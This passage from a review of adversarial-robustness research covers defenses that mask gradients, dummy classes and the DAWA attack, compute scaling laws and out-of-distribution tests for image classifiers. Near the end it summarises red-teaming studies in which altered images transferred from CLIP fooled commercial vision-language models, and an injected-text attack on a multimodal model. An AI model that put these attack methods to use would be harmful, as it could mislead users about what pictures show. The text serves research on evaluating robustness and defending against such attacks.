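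Lee and Kim proposed their own version of purification, which cleans each image eight times, using little noise at first and more later. Under PGD with EOT, it kept 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 9 points more than DiffPure. Its accuracy was 70.47% under AutoAttack and 88.40% under BPDA. Anyone who reported only the AutoAttack figure could have claimed a result close to the top of the ranking, and the BPDA figure alone would have been far above it.

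Diffusion purification therefore gives some real robustness, at least against the attacks tried so far. An ordinary classifier has practically none under these attacks, while the best purification result here was above 55% without adversarial training. On ImageNet at the 4/255 limit, Lee and Kim's version scored 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best of three older adversarially trained networks of the same type. But they ran only 20 PGD steps on ImageNet instead of 200, so that lead is less certain.

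### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defense loosely inspired by human vision. Their network receives noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It makes predictions from several inner layers as well as the last one, and combines them with a rule that keeps any single layer from dominating. An attack that fools the last layer often leaves the earlier ones unaffected.

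The designers had another reason for confidence. When they changed an image so that the network assigned it to another class, the changes looked like that class to a person. With ordinary networks, such changes usually look like random noise. Asymmetrical adversarial training had passed a similar visual test before attacks by Tramèr and colleagues lowered its score.

Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, re-evaluated the defense later in 2024 and found that its randomness and its rule for combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques lowered robust accuracy to below 15% on both CIFAR-10 (from 62%) and CIFAR-100 (from 48%). Gradients can apparently look meaningful to a person and still be of little use to an attack. The defense grew out of ideas about vision, so its high score under AutoAttack was probably a side effect of the randomness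 and the combining rule.

### Giving the attack a harmless wrong label

The defenses so far made AutoAttack's gradients worse, whereas dummy classes, which Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, give the attack the wrong goal. Ordinary adversarial training requires a network to give a natural picture and its attacked version the same label, which tends to lower clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues relaxed this requirement by adding a second output for every class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs, including "dog" and "dummy dog". Training pushes natural pictures of dogs toward "dog" and attacked ones toward "dummy dog". When the network is used, both outputs count as "dog".

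Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why this misleads AutoAttack. Its attacks try to make some other output exceed the correct one, and training has made the dummy output the easiest to raise. In this example, a picture of a dog starts with logits of 6 for "dog", 4 for "dummy dog" and 3 for "cat":

| | "Dog" | "Dummy dog" | "Cat" | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
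| Before the attack | 6 | 4 | 3 | dog |
| After an attack on "dog" alone | 4 | 7 | 3 | dog |
| After an attack on both dog outputs | 3 | 2 | 5 | cat |

In the second row, the highest output is no longer "dog", so the attack has reached its goal. The final label is still right because "dummy dog" counts as "dog". For a real misclassification, the attacker has to satisfy

max( z_y , z_y+K ) < max over all other outputs i of zᵢ

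where K is the number of real classes, z_y is the logit for the correct class and z_y+K is the logit for its dummy. AutoAttack's loss is not consistent for this defense, in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues had used in 2020, because it can improve without bringing the attack closer to a real success.

The new attack, DAWA, pushes down both outputs at once:

L = w · CE( z′, y ) + (1 − w) · CE( z′, y + K ), with w = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_y+K)) )

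CE is the cross-entropy loss. The logits z′ are the original logits divided by the gap between the two highest, which keeps large logits from making the gradient vanish. The weight w shifts the attack toward the higher of the two outputs. Yu and colleagues got the best results against one defense with c at about 2. At that value, "dog" gets 98% of the weight if it is ahead of "dummy dog" by 2, and 73% if it is ahead by 0.5. With a very large c, the attack works on only one output at a time and becomes weaker.

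They attacked three existing forms of adversarial training to which Wang and colleagues had added dummy classes. All the attacks used the 8/255 limit. The last column gives results for a longer version of DAWA that also tries each wrong class in turn.

| Training method with dummy classes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
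| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-100 | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result against the first of these defenses after three steps, while AutoAttack runs for about 4,900 steps. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures for that defense, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer version of DAWA, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the drop is about 30 points either way.

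An evaluator might also repair AutoAttack by merging each pair of outputs into one, keeping the higher logit. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the merged output would not be enough, but they don't report testing this. DAWA's weaker results with a very large c fit their argument, since a very large c lets the attack work on only one output of each pair at a time, as merging would.

A network with dummy classes appears to meet all three of RobustBench's admission rules, since it is deterministic, has ordinary gradients and runs no optimization loop. The April 2026 CIFAR-10 ranking does not list such a model, but with a score of 58.61%, a small ResNet-18 would have been level with the best network of that size, which was trained on 100 million synthetic images.

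Yu and colleagues write that these defenses "deliberately exploit" weaknesses in the usual tests, but they offer no evidence of what Wang and colleagues intended. Wang and colleagues presented dummy classes as a way to end the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The design follows from that aim, and it would mislead AutoAttack whether or not anyone had planned it.

The DAWA results suggest that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains. One ResNet-18 on RobustBench, trained without additional images, has 85.71% clean accuracy and 52.48% robust accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training with dummy classes gives about 3 points more clean accuracy than that model but, under DAWA, 23 points less robust accuracy.

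## How far more compute can raise the score

The latest records came from using more computing power to train larger networks on more synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 73.71% record at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take roughly a billion times the computation they had used.

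### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers had mostly used such formulas to plan language models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using nearly every image only once.

They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). This compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a value of 0 means that they match. Seven generator settings gave values from 35.54, the worst, to 1.65. The main formula is

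L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′, where B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network could remove, and the second is the loss that more images could remove. E′ is the floor, the loss that would remain even if N and D were unlimited.

The fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Since ε is positive, worse images raise the floor. Since ζ is negative, they also shrink B′, so adding more of them helps less.

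A straight line converts the loss into accuracy: accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. The record model has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the formula gives:

| Part of the loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Network size | 0.059 |
| Number of images | 0.075 |
| Floor | 0.561 |
| Total | 0.695 |

This corresponds to an accuracy of 73.7% under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about 1 point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The model scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, slightly better than predicted, perhaps because its training also included real CIFAR-10 images. The formula therefore worked for a run with about six times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. According to the formula, the floor also accounts for four fifths of the remaining loss.

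### Smaller networks and more images

Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations. Almost four fifths of them go into making the attacked images.

The formula shows how to divide a fixed number of operations between a larger network and more images. Network size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the best network has about 9 times as many weights and trains on about 11 times as many images.

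By this standard, the earlier record models were too large. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Wang and colleagues had in 2023, but trained a network less than a third the size, with 79 million weights, on more images. The smaller network scored 71.59%, about 1 point higher than the older one. They could also match the older score with 20% less computation.

Their record model took over 10²¹ operations. According to the fitted constants, ten times as many would add about 2.4 points with images of the same quality, and another tenfold increase would add about 1.8.

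### Where the 90% comes from

With a network and training set of unlimited size and perfect images, the predicted loss falls to E = 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% robust accuracy. If the images are only as good as those from PFGM++, one of the three best generators in the study, the predicted loss stops at 0.56 and accuracy at 84%. The difference of about 6 points therefore depends on a perfect image generator, which does not exist.

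Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

They fitted two other formulas. One follows the lowest loss reached with each amount of computation. The other is more complicated and allows poor images to limit the benefit of adding more. The table converts both formulas' predicted losses into accuracy with the same straight line.

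| Formula | Training images | Accuracy at 10²⁵ operations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss for each amount of computation | PFGM++ | 88% | None |
| Main formula | PFGM++ | 80% | 84% |
| More complicated formula | PFGM++ | 79% | 85% |
| Main formula | Perfect | 86% | 90% |
| More complicated formula | Perfect | 84% | 87% |

All three of Bartoldson and colleagues' approaches support their main practical advice, to train smaller networks on more images, but they disagree about the ceiling, although the paper describes their conclusions as similar. The formula without a floor predicts 88% at 10²⁵ operations, which is higher than the other two allow for the same images with any amount of computation. So whether the analysis predicts a ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula.

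The training runs cover too narrow a range of compute to show which formula is right. They span three powers of ten, from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and the compute estimated for human performance is almost ten powers of ten beyond that range. The line that converts loss into accuracy also can't hold at every loss, because it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero.

### Three people and GPT-4

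A floor in a fitted curve may just mean that the formula is wrong, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled each attacked image, rated their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the original. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, also labelled the attacked images.

On average, the three people labelled about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly, or 64%. GPT-4 got 1,160 right, or 44%.

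Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer shows what its label says. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. On 39% of the 727 invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

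The estimate of human accuracy on the whole test set assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. A second estimate repeats the calculation without the 727 invalid images.

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71% | 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49% |
| Average person | (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46% | (7,371 + 1,574) / 9,273 = 96.46% |

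The 90.46% is very close to the 89.8% from the main formula, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for the ceiling.

### Does the human study support the ceiling?

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The three people never saw the other 7,371 images, and if they had mislabelled 2% of those, the human figure would fall to 89.0%. The match also depends on the choice of formula, since the more complicated one gives a ceiling of 87%.

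The attack did not cause all of the human errors. The set of 2,629 images was harder than average, because it included 632 that the network got wrong even without an attack. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, so they also mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the originals. They made about 950 errors on the attacked images, and a third or more of these might have happened without the attack.

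The corrected scores are not independent evidence either, because removing images that people got wrong is bound to raise the human score, and removing only images that this network got wrong is bound to raise the network's. A different network might have correctly classified some of the images this one got wrong.

The three participants worked at home, knew the images had been attacked and were familiar with CIFAR-10. Their familiarity probably helped them, but expecting to be fooled may have made them less confident. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, and they put some of the images in a public online quiz. A larger study would not be hard to organize, since *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) recruited 330 people online to look at images with changes of up to 8/255. However, that study asked only whether someone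 had altered the image, not what it showed.

Also, AutoAttack made these images to fool a network, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues note that the 90.46% does not measure how well people would do under direct attack. People would probably do worse. An attack on a network that classified images exactly as people do might find invalid versions of many more test images, and the ceiling for such a network would then be below 90%.

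Human accuracy is not a strict limit on the score, however, because a network could use information that people miss. An attacked picture of a horse may look like a dog to everyone and still contain traces of the horse that a network could learn to use, and the network would get credit for answering "horse".

Even so, the study gives good reason to think that the usual limit of 8/255 is too loose for some pictures. The limit is supposed to be small enough to leave the correct label unchanged, and a few hundred counterexamples show that it sometimes isn't, even if the exact number is uncertain. In those cases, a network that agrees with people loses points. Training may have the same problem, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker 10-step attack used in training could also make a horse look like a dog.

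*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports that changes within the 8/255 limit can alter the class a person sees. The paper defends the "Ensemble everything everywhere" network, so it is not a neutral source. It reports that the attack on that network used changes well beyond the limit, and that the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test within it.

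In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked models that answer questions about pictures, trying to make them describe a soccer ball as a cube. The successful attack on an ordinary model looked like noise and left the ball round, while the attack on an adversarially trained model had to make the ball look like a cube. This fits the idea that attacks on robust models more often change what the picture shows, but the result comes from the same laboratory, and one co-author, Stanislav Fort, designed the "Ensemble everything everywhere" network.

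### Other estimates

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion about cost a few months earlier. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, loss function, number of attack steps and length of training, with or without a million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack score in each of 19 ranges of computation and fitted

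accuracy = 50.86 · C^0.01

where C is the amount of computation. Each tenfold increase multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Even a thousandfold increase would give just 64%.

With enough compute, this formula would predict a score above 100%, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 90%. It also shows that a curve fitted to one way of training may be a poor guide to another. Wang and colleagues had already reached 70.69% earlier that year, with more and better synthetic images, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that models trained with synthetic images gained much more from additional compute. The same caution applies to Bartoldson and colleagues' curve, which they fitted only to WideResNets trained with TRADES.

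Debenedetti and colleagues' best model scored 60.14%. When they copied the settings of a model that Gowal and colleagues had reported at 63.58%, they got 59.92% and could not find the reason for the gap. This 3.66-point difference between two supposedly identical runs is larger than many gaps on the leaderboard. The study shares an author, Bhavya Kailkhura, with Bartoldson and colleagues' work, so the two are not fully independent.

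*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives a lower ceiling. When classes overlap, as when a blurred picture could be a cat or a dog, even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes, at a rate called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun estimated how the CIFAR-10 classes are distributed, spread each image's label over all the allowed changes and calculated how much the classes would then overlap. They concluded that certified robust accuracy can't exceed 67.49%, even when changes are limited to 2/255. The best actual result they cite is 62.84%.

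Zhang and Sun derive this bound from the data alone, without assuming any particular classifier. If it held for every classifier, it would also limit true robust accuracy, and the limit would be even lower at 8/255. But Bartoldson and colleagues' model scores 73.71% at 8/255, so either AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images or the bound is too low. The bound is more likely to be wrong, because AutoAttack has been reliable on ordinary adversarially trained networks, while Zhang and Sun had to use a limited sample to estimate the distribution of images with 3,072 values each.

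No later study appears to have tested the 90% ceiling directly, and the RobustBench record is much too low to show whether progress stops near 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attacks' success rate fell by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in network size. But that figure is an average over random changes, masks and similar alterations, which are much weaker than an attack that searches for the worst case.

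### Computing more at test time

All these estimates are for computation during training. McDonald and colleagues, including Bartoldson and Kailkhura, call CIFAR-10 robustness unsolved and the scaling of existing adversarial training "highly inefficient". They studied whether models that handle both images and text become more robust when they do more computation while answering.

In these tests, computing more at test time helped only models that already had some robustness. In one, a white-box attacker altered a picture containing an insult to make the model repeat the insult. The researchers told the model to ignore any text in the picture and measured the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher loss means a less successful attack. For a model with extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1. For a model with less adversarial training, it made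 almost no difference (7.0 and 7.2), and the attack on a model with none succeeded despite the instruction.

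## Whether a higher score protects against other changes to an image

The 73.71% record covers only changes within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Images can also change in color, shape or weather, and attackers may use methods that no designer trained against. A higher score usually means more robustness to other ℓp attacks and on other photographs of the same ten classes, although robustness still drops substantially in both cases. The score is almost no help in predicting robustness to some attacks that distort an image.

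### Other ℓp limits

Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved in 2019 that robustness under one ℓp limit can conflict with robustness under another. A simplified version of their argument uses images with one strong feature and 1,000 weak ones. In class A, the strong feature is +1 and each weak feature is +0.01. Class B has the opposite signs.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.02 can change every weak feature of an A picture from +0.01 to −0.01, but can barely change the strong one. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2, which caps the sum of all the changes, can change the strong feature of a B picture from −1 to +1, but then can't change the weak ones. Both attacks produce the same picture, with a strong feature of +1 and weak features of −0.01, so one of the attackers succeeds whichever label the classifier gives it.

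Tramèr and Boneh also saw such conflicts on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Networks trained against several kinds of change at once were less robust to each kind than networks trained against that kind alone.

The conflict is milder among published models than in this example. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model's score on the standard test predicts its score on other tests. The researchers evaluated 706 models, taking 187 from RobustBench and other published work and training the rest themselves. This took about 60,700 evaluations, so they replaced AutoAttack with an attack that gives similar results about 32 times as fast.

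For each new test, they fitted a straight line to the models' scores and calculated R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains. An R² of 1 means the standard score predicts the new score exactly, and 0 means it doesn't help. R² was above 0.7 for every ℓp test. For CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255, these tests used an ℓ∞ limit of 12/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The standard score predicted robustness to a larger change of the same type better than robustness to a change of the other type.

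An R² of 0.7 still allows large exceptions. For example, Gowal and colleagues' network ranked far lower under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞ in Scionis and colleagues' comparison.

### Attacks that designers did not train against

Four of the attacks in *OODRobustBench* have no ℓp limit. ReColor shifts an image's colors, and StAdv moves its pixels slightly. The other two, PPGD and LPA, limit a perceptual distance, which compares two images by a neural network's responses to them instead of their pixel values.

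On CIFAR-10, the standard score predicted robustness to ReColor well but robustness to PPGD poorly. For LPA and StAdv, R² was close to zero, so a designer who raises the standard score has little reason to expect better robustness to either attack.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks trained with different methods, and shows how specialized their robustness can be. The first network is a ResNet-18, and the others are larger ResNet-50s.

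| Trained against | Standard ℓ∞ test | Average of two other ℓp attacks | Average of four non-ℓp attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor, averaging the losses | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| StAdv | 0.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Changes within a perceptual distance | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% |
| The same, with variation regularization | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% |

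The network in the last row was trained with variation regularization, a method meant for unseen attacks. It did best against the non-ℓp attacks, but on the standard test it was almost 15 points below Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model. Part of its advantage is against attacks that were not entirely new to it, because PPGD and LPA limit the same kind of distance that it trained on. The second row fits Tramèr and Boneh's finding, since training against four attacks at once lowered the standard test score by about 10 points, even with a larger network.

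A few models did much better against unseen attacks than their standard scores suggested. Pang and colleagues' model, which uses a method called hypersphere embedding, scored only 53.8% on the standard test but averaged 46.2% over all six unseen attacks. Wang and colleagues' model had the highest standard score, 70.7%, but scored 35.8% on the unseen attacks.

The good result for Pang and colleagues' model may be partly a measurement error. Croce and colleagues found that the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 70 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Networks with unusual outputs have often defeated attacks that weren't adapted to them, so settling the question would require an attack tailored to this model.

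Other benchmarks also give little reason to rely on the ℓp score for unseen attacks. Dai and colleagues' *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but under the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Daniel Kang, Max Kaufmann and colleagues, includes attacks that look like natural damage, such as simulated snowflakes arranged to cause as much confusion as possible. In a later version, they added 18 new attacks on ImageNet classifiers and concluded that existing measures did not capture robustness to attacks like these.

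### Other photographs

The standard score predicts robustness much better when the attack stays the same and the photographs change. Li and colleagues used four alternative image collections for each dataset, along with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and snow, each at five strengths. They attacked these pictures within the usual limits. For most of the new sets, R² was above 0.9.

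Croce and colleagues had already reported a clear correlation on three alternative image sets. Li and colleagues note that this result came from only 39 models, all ResNets or WideResNets, so a linear relationship was unsurprising and not a reliable basis for predictions. Their own result covers far more varied models. Clean accuracy did not predict robustness on the new CIFAR-10 images, so the correlation isn't explained just by better networks being better at everything.

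The correlation was weaker for fog, low contrast, noise and a collection of drawings and other artistic renditions, and it weakened further when Li and colleagues left out the poorer models. A 20-point lead on RobustBench is therefore good evidence that a model is more robust on new pictures, but a one-point lead near the top is weak evidence that it is more robust in fog.

A model's score on the standard test can be a poor predictor of its robustness to other changes. Helper-based adversarial training, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, scored 60.9% on that test. Adding random noise before the attack lowered its score by 46 points, compared with an average of 9 points across all models.

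Even where the ranking stays the same, the scores drop a lot. The table shows the average drop, and then the score the fitted line predicts for a model with a perfect standard score.

| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on other pictures, in points | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| Average loss under unseen attacks, in points | 18 | 42 | 22 |
| Predicted score on other pictures | 66% | 71% | 43% |
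| Predicted score under unseen attacks | 52% | 35% | 52% |

The ℓ2 models lose 42 points partly because one of their unseen attacks can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 distance more than three times the limit they were trained for.

The predicted scores assume that the same straight line continues to 100%, although no model in the study scored much above 70% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. They are a reason for caution about current methods, but they don't predict what a new one might achieve. The predicted scores for individual changes range from nearly 0 to 100%. On ImageNet pictures with fog, a 10-point gain on the standard test brings a gain of only about 1 point.

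Li and colleagues also point out that models with higher standard scores lose more points when the pictures or attacks change. In their published comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model lost about 31 points on average over the other pictures and unseen attacks, and the weakest lost 18. The best model also started from a higher score, so in proportion it did slightly better than the weakest on other pictures, keeping 63% of its standard score against 58%. Under unseen attacks it did worse, keeping 51% against 57%.

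### Fog without an attacker

Snow, blur and fog can also cause errors without an attack. Croce and colleagues' software instructions include an example that uses 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest simulated fog.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defense | 94.78% | 0.00% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 87.03% | 49.25% | 38.8% |
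| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% | 31.1% |

Adversarial training made these networks 36 to 52 points worse on foggy images. The differences in clean accuracy are far too small to explain this drop. Among the three robust networks, higher robust accuracy didn't mean better results in fog.

One explanation, from research on image frequencies, is that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine patterns and rely more on broad ones. Attacks within a small ℓ∞ limit usually add fine patterns, while fog hides broad ones by lowering contrast over large areas.

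Adversarial training improves average accuracy across all the kinds of damage in the standard CIFAR-10 collection, although fog is an exception. Croce and colleagues saw the clearest gains in networks trained against ℓ2 changes.

A designer who cares only about natural damage to images can do better without adversarial training. CARD-Deck, the leader of RobustBench's separate ranking for image corruptions, correctly classified 83.5% of Li and colleagues' altered and alternative pictures without an attack, compared with 76.0% for Wang and colleagues' robust network. But CARD-Deck's robust accuracy on the standard ℓ∞ test was only 1.0%.

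### The cost in clean accuracy

The model Mądry and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018 has a clean accuracy 7.6 points lower than the ordinary network on RobustBench. The gap is 2.6 points for the record model of 2021 and 1.1 points for the record model of 2024.

Most of this improvement came from additional training images. Among models trained without them, the most robust on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 86.10%, slightly lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' model. Its robust accuracy is 14 points higher, so the better training methods increased robustness but did not remove the loss of clean accuracy.

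The 1.1-point gap also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. CARD-Deck reaches 96.5% on unaltered pictures, nearly 3 points more than the 2024 record model. The gap can be much larger on ImageNet, where it was 17 points in Maho and colleagues' tests.

Some robust models lose no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a more accurate one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, 4 points below the robustness record. Under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the best model of 2021 had 95.74% clean accuracy, about a point more than the ordinary network, and 82.32% robust accuracy. On this dataset, a model can apparently be robust to small enough changes without losing clean accuracy.

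### Side effects of robust training

Robust networks can be useful even where nobody expects an attack. Salman and colleagues (2020) reused ImageNet networks for other image classification tasks, which is called transfer learning. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself but often did better on the new tasks. The gain depended on the task and on the size of the adversarial changes used in training.

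Robust networks also have gradients that are easier to interpret. For an ordinary network, a picture of which pixels matter most looks much like noise. Tsipras and colleagues (2018) found that in robust networks the picture matches features a person would notice, such as the outline of an animal. Interpretable gradients can help researchers understand a network, but they are weak evidence of robustness, since the broken "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense had them too.

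Other side effects are harmful. In the ℓ∞ models that Croce and colleagues measured, confidence differed from accuracy by 21 points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Adjusting the softmax temperature after training removes much, but not all, of this error.

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes also made networks worse than an ordinary one at detecting pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. A classifier should have low confidence about a picture of a house number, for instance, and that low confidence can serve as a warning. Additional training images did not help the ℓ∞ networks as they help ordinary ones. Networks trained against ℓ2 changes did about as well as the ordinary network.

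Croce and colleagues also tested whether robust networks reveal more about their training images than an ordinary network does. Some revealed more and others less, and the amount was not strongly related to robust accuracy.

### Which attackers keep to a small limit?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued that most papers on defenses studied abstract games without a specific security problem behind them. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can cover the sign or knock it down, so he doesn't need the imperceptible changes that the usual threat model assumes.

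An attacker may not need to alter a picture. Suppose he can keep submitting new photographs of dogs, trucks or other CIFAR-10 objects, and needs only one to be misclassified. If his photographs are like the test images, he needs about 19 tries on average against the ordinary network, which gets 5.2% of them wrong. He needs about 16 against the 2024 record model and about 8 against Mądry and colleagues' model. Adversarial training makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

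Evidence from industry supports part of Gilmer and colleagues' criticism. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, includes a case study of phishing websites, which imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. The attackers evaded an image-based detector with simple tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that companies give research on adversarial examples a low priority because simple methods like these work. But attackers may use simple methods only because they haven't needed better ones.

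A small ℓp limit can be realistic when an attacker supplies a digital image directly. Croce and colleagues cite research on ad blockers that recognize advertisements by their appearance and on systems that detect copyrighted material. In both cases the attacker controls the exact pixel values and wants the picture or video to look normal to people. Attacks on cameras in the physical world are usually more complicated, and Croce and colleagues warn that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety in real use.

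Defenders of the ℓp limit, including Carlini and colleagues in 2019, argue that it is a minimal test that any robust network should pass. This justifies using the test to reject weak defenses, but it doesn't show that a higher score makes a system safer against other attackers.

Gains in the standard score carried over in part to other pictures and unseen attacks. Between TRADES, from 2019, and Wang and colleagues' 2023 model, the standard score in Li and colleagues' tests rose by 18.1 points, robustness on other pictures by 12.8, and robustness to unseen attacks by 9.3. These gains are too large to dismiss the progress as an artifact of the test, although the average for unseen attacks includes ℓp attacks, which the standard score predicts better.

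Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, accept that adversarial examples had mostly been a curiosity and that critics were right to ask "so what?" They argue that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have changed this. People ask these models whether a news photograph is real or which product to buy, and assume the model sees what they see. An attacker who alters the picture can make the model give a confident answer about something else. The alteration must be imperceptible because the user might notice a visible one, such as a sticker.

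Zhang and colleagues used an old method. They ran PGD on several public CLIP models, which match pictures with text, and relied on the altered pictures to also fool commercial systems whose weights they did not have. The targets included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six models mistake one person for another or miss sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The researchers call these figures a lower bound, since a real attacker could test many altered pictures in private and use only the ones that work.

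The attack can't make a model say just anything. If a user asks Grok who died today, an altered picture of a headline won't make it name a living celebrity, because it can check the news. But if the headline says a famous billionaire has died and the user asks "who is it?", Grok may interpret the altered picture as a portrait of Elon Musk and give his name. Grok then appears to confirm his death to anyone who sees the headline and the answer together.

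Training a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this attack, because the model is already answering honestly about what it sees. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defense has to come from more robust vision, a problem they call "still largely unsolved". Gilmer and colleagues had asked for a concrete situation in which small, hidden changes matter, and this attack provides one. But it targets systems very different from the classifiers that RobustBench ranks, which choose from a fixed list of labels.

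## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Researchers have attacked image classifiers for more than a decade, so there are enough finished cases to compare. In the table, designers could "tune" to an attack if they could run it while still changing their defense.

| Case | Who chose the attack | Could the designers tune to it? | What exposed the error | How long that took | What was left |
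|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (2015) | The designers | Yes | The same attack with rescaled logits | 8 months | Attacks needed changes about 10% to 80% larger |
| Ten detectors (2016–2017) | The designers | Yes | Attacks on classifier and detector together | Under a year | Nothing for five, a little for the others |
| Nine ICLR defenses (2018) | The designers | Yes | BPDA, EOT and reparameterization | Most fell before the conference | 0% to 55% accuracy for seven; two held up |
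| Thirteen defenses (2018–2020) | The designers, mostly with adaptive attacks | Yes | Simpler attacks with better-chosen losses | Up to about two years | From nothing to roughly the level of plain adversarial training |
| Neural ODE (2021) | RobustBench, using AutoAttack | Yes | Images made on another network, then better gradients | About two years to find the cause | Nothing beyond the base network |
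| DiffPure (2022) | The designers, using AutoAttack | Yes | More accurate gradients | About a year | About 46% |
| "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024) | The designers, using AutoAttack | Yes | Standard adaptive attacks | Months | Under 15%, though a later paper disputes this |
| MeanSparse (2024) | RobustBench, using AutoAttack | Yes | BPDA | Under two years | Nothing beyond the base network |
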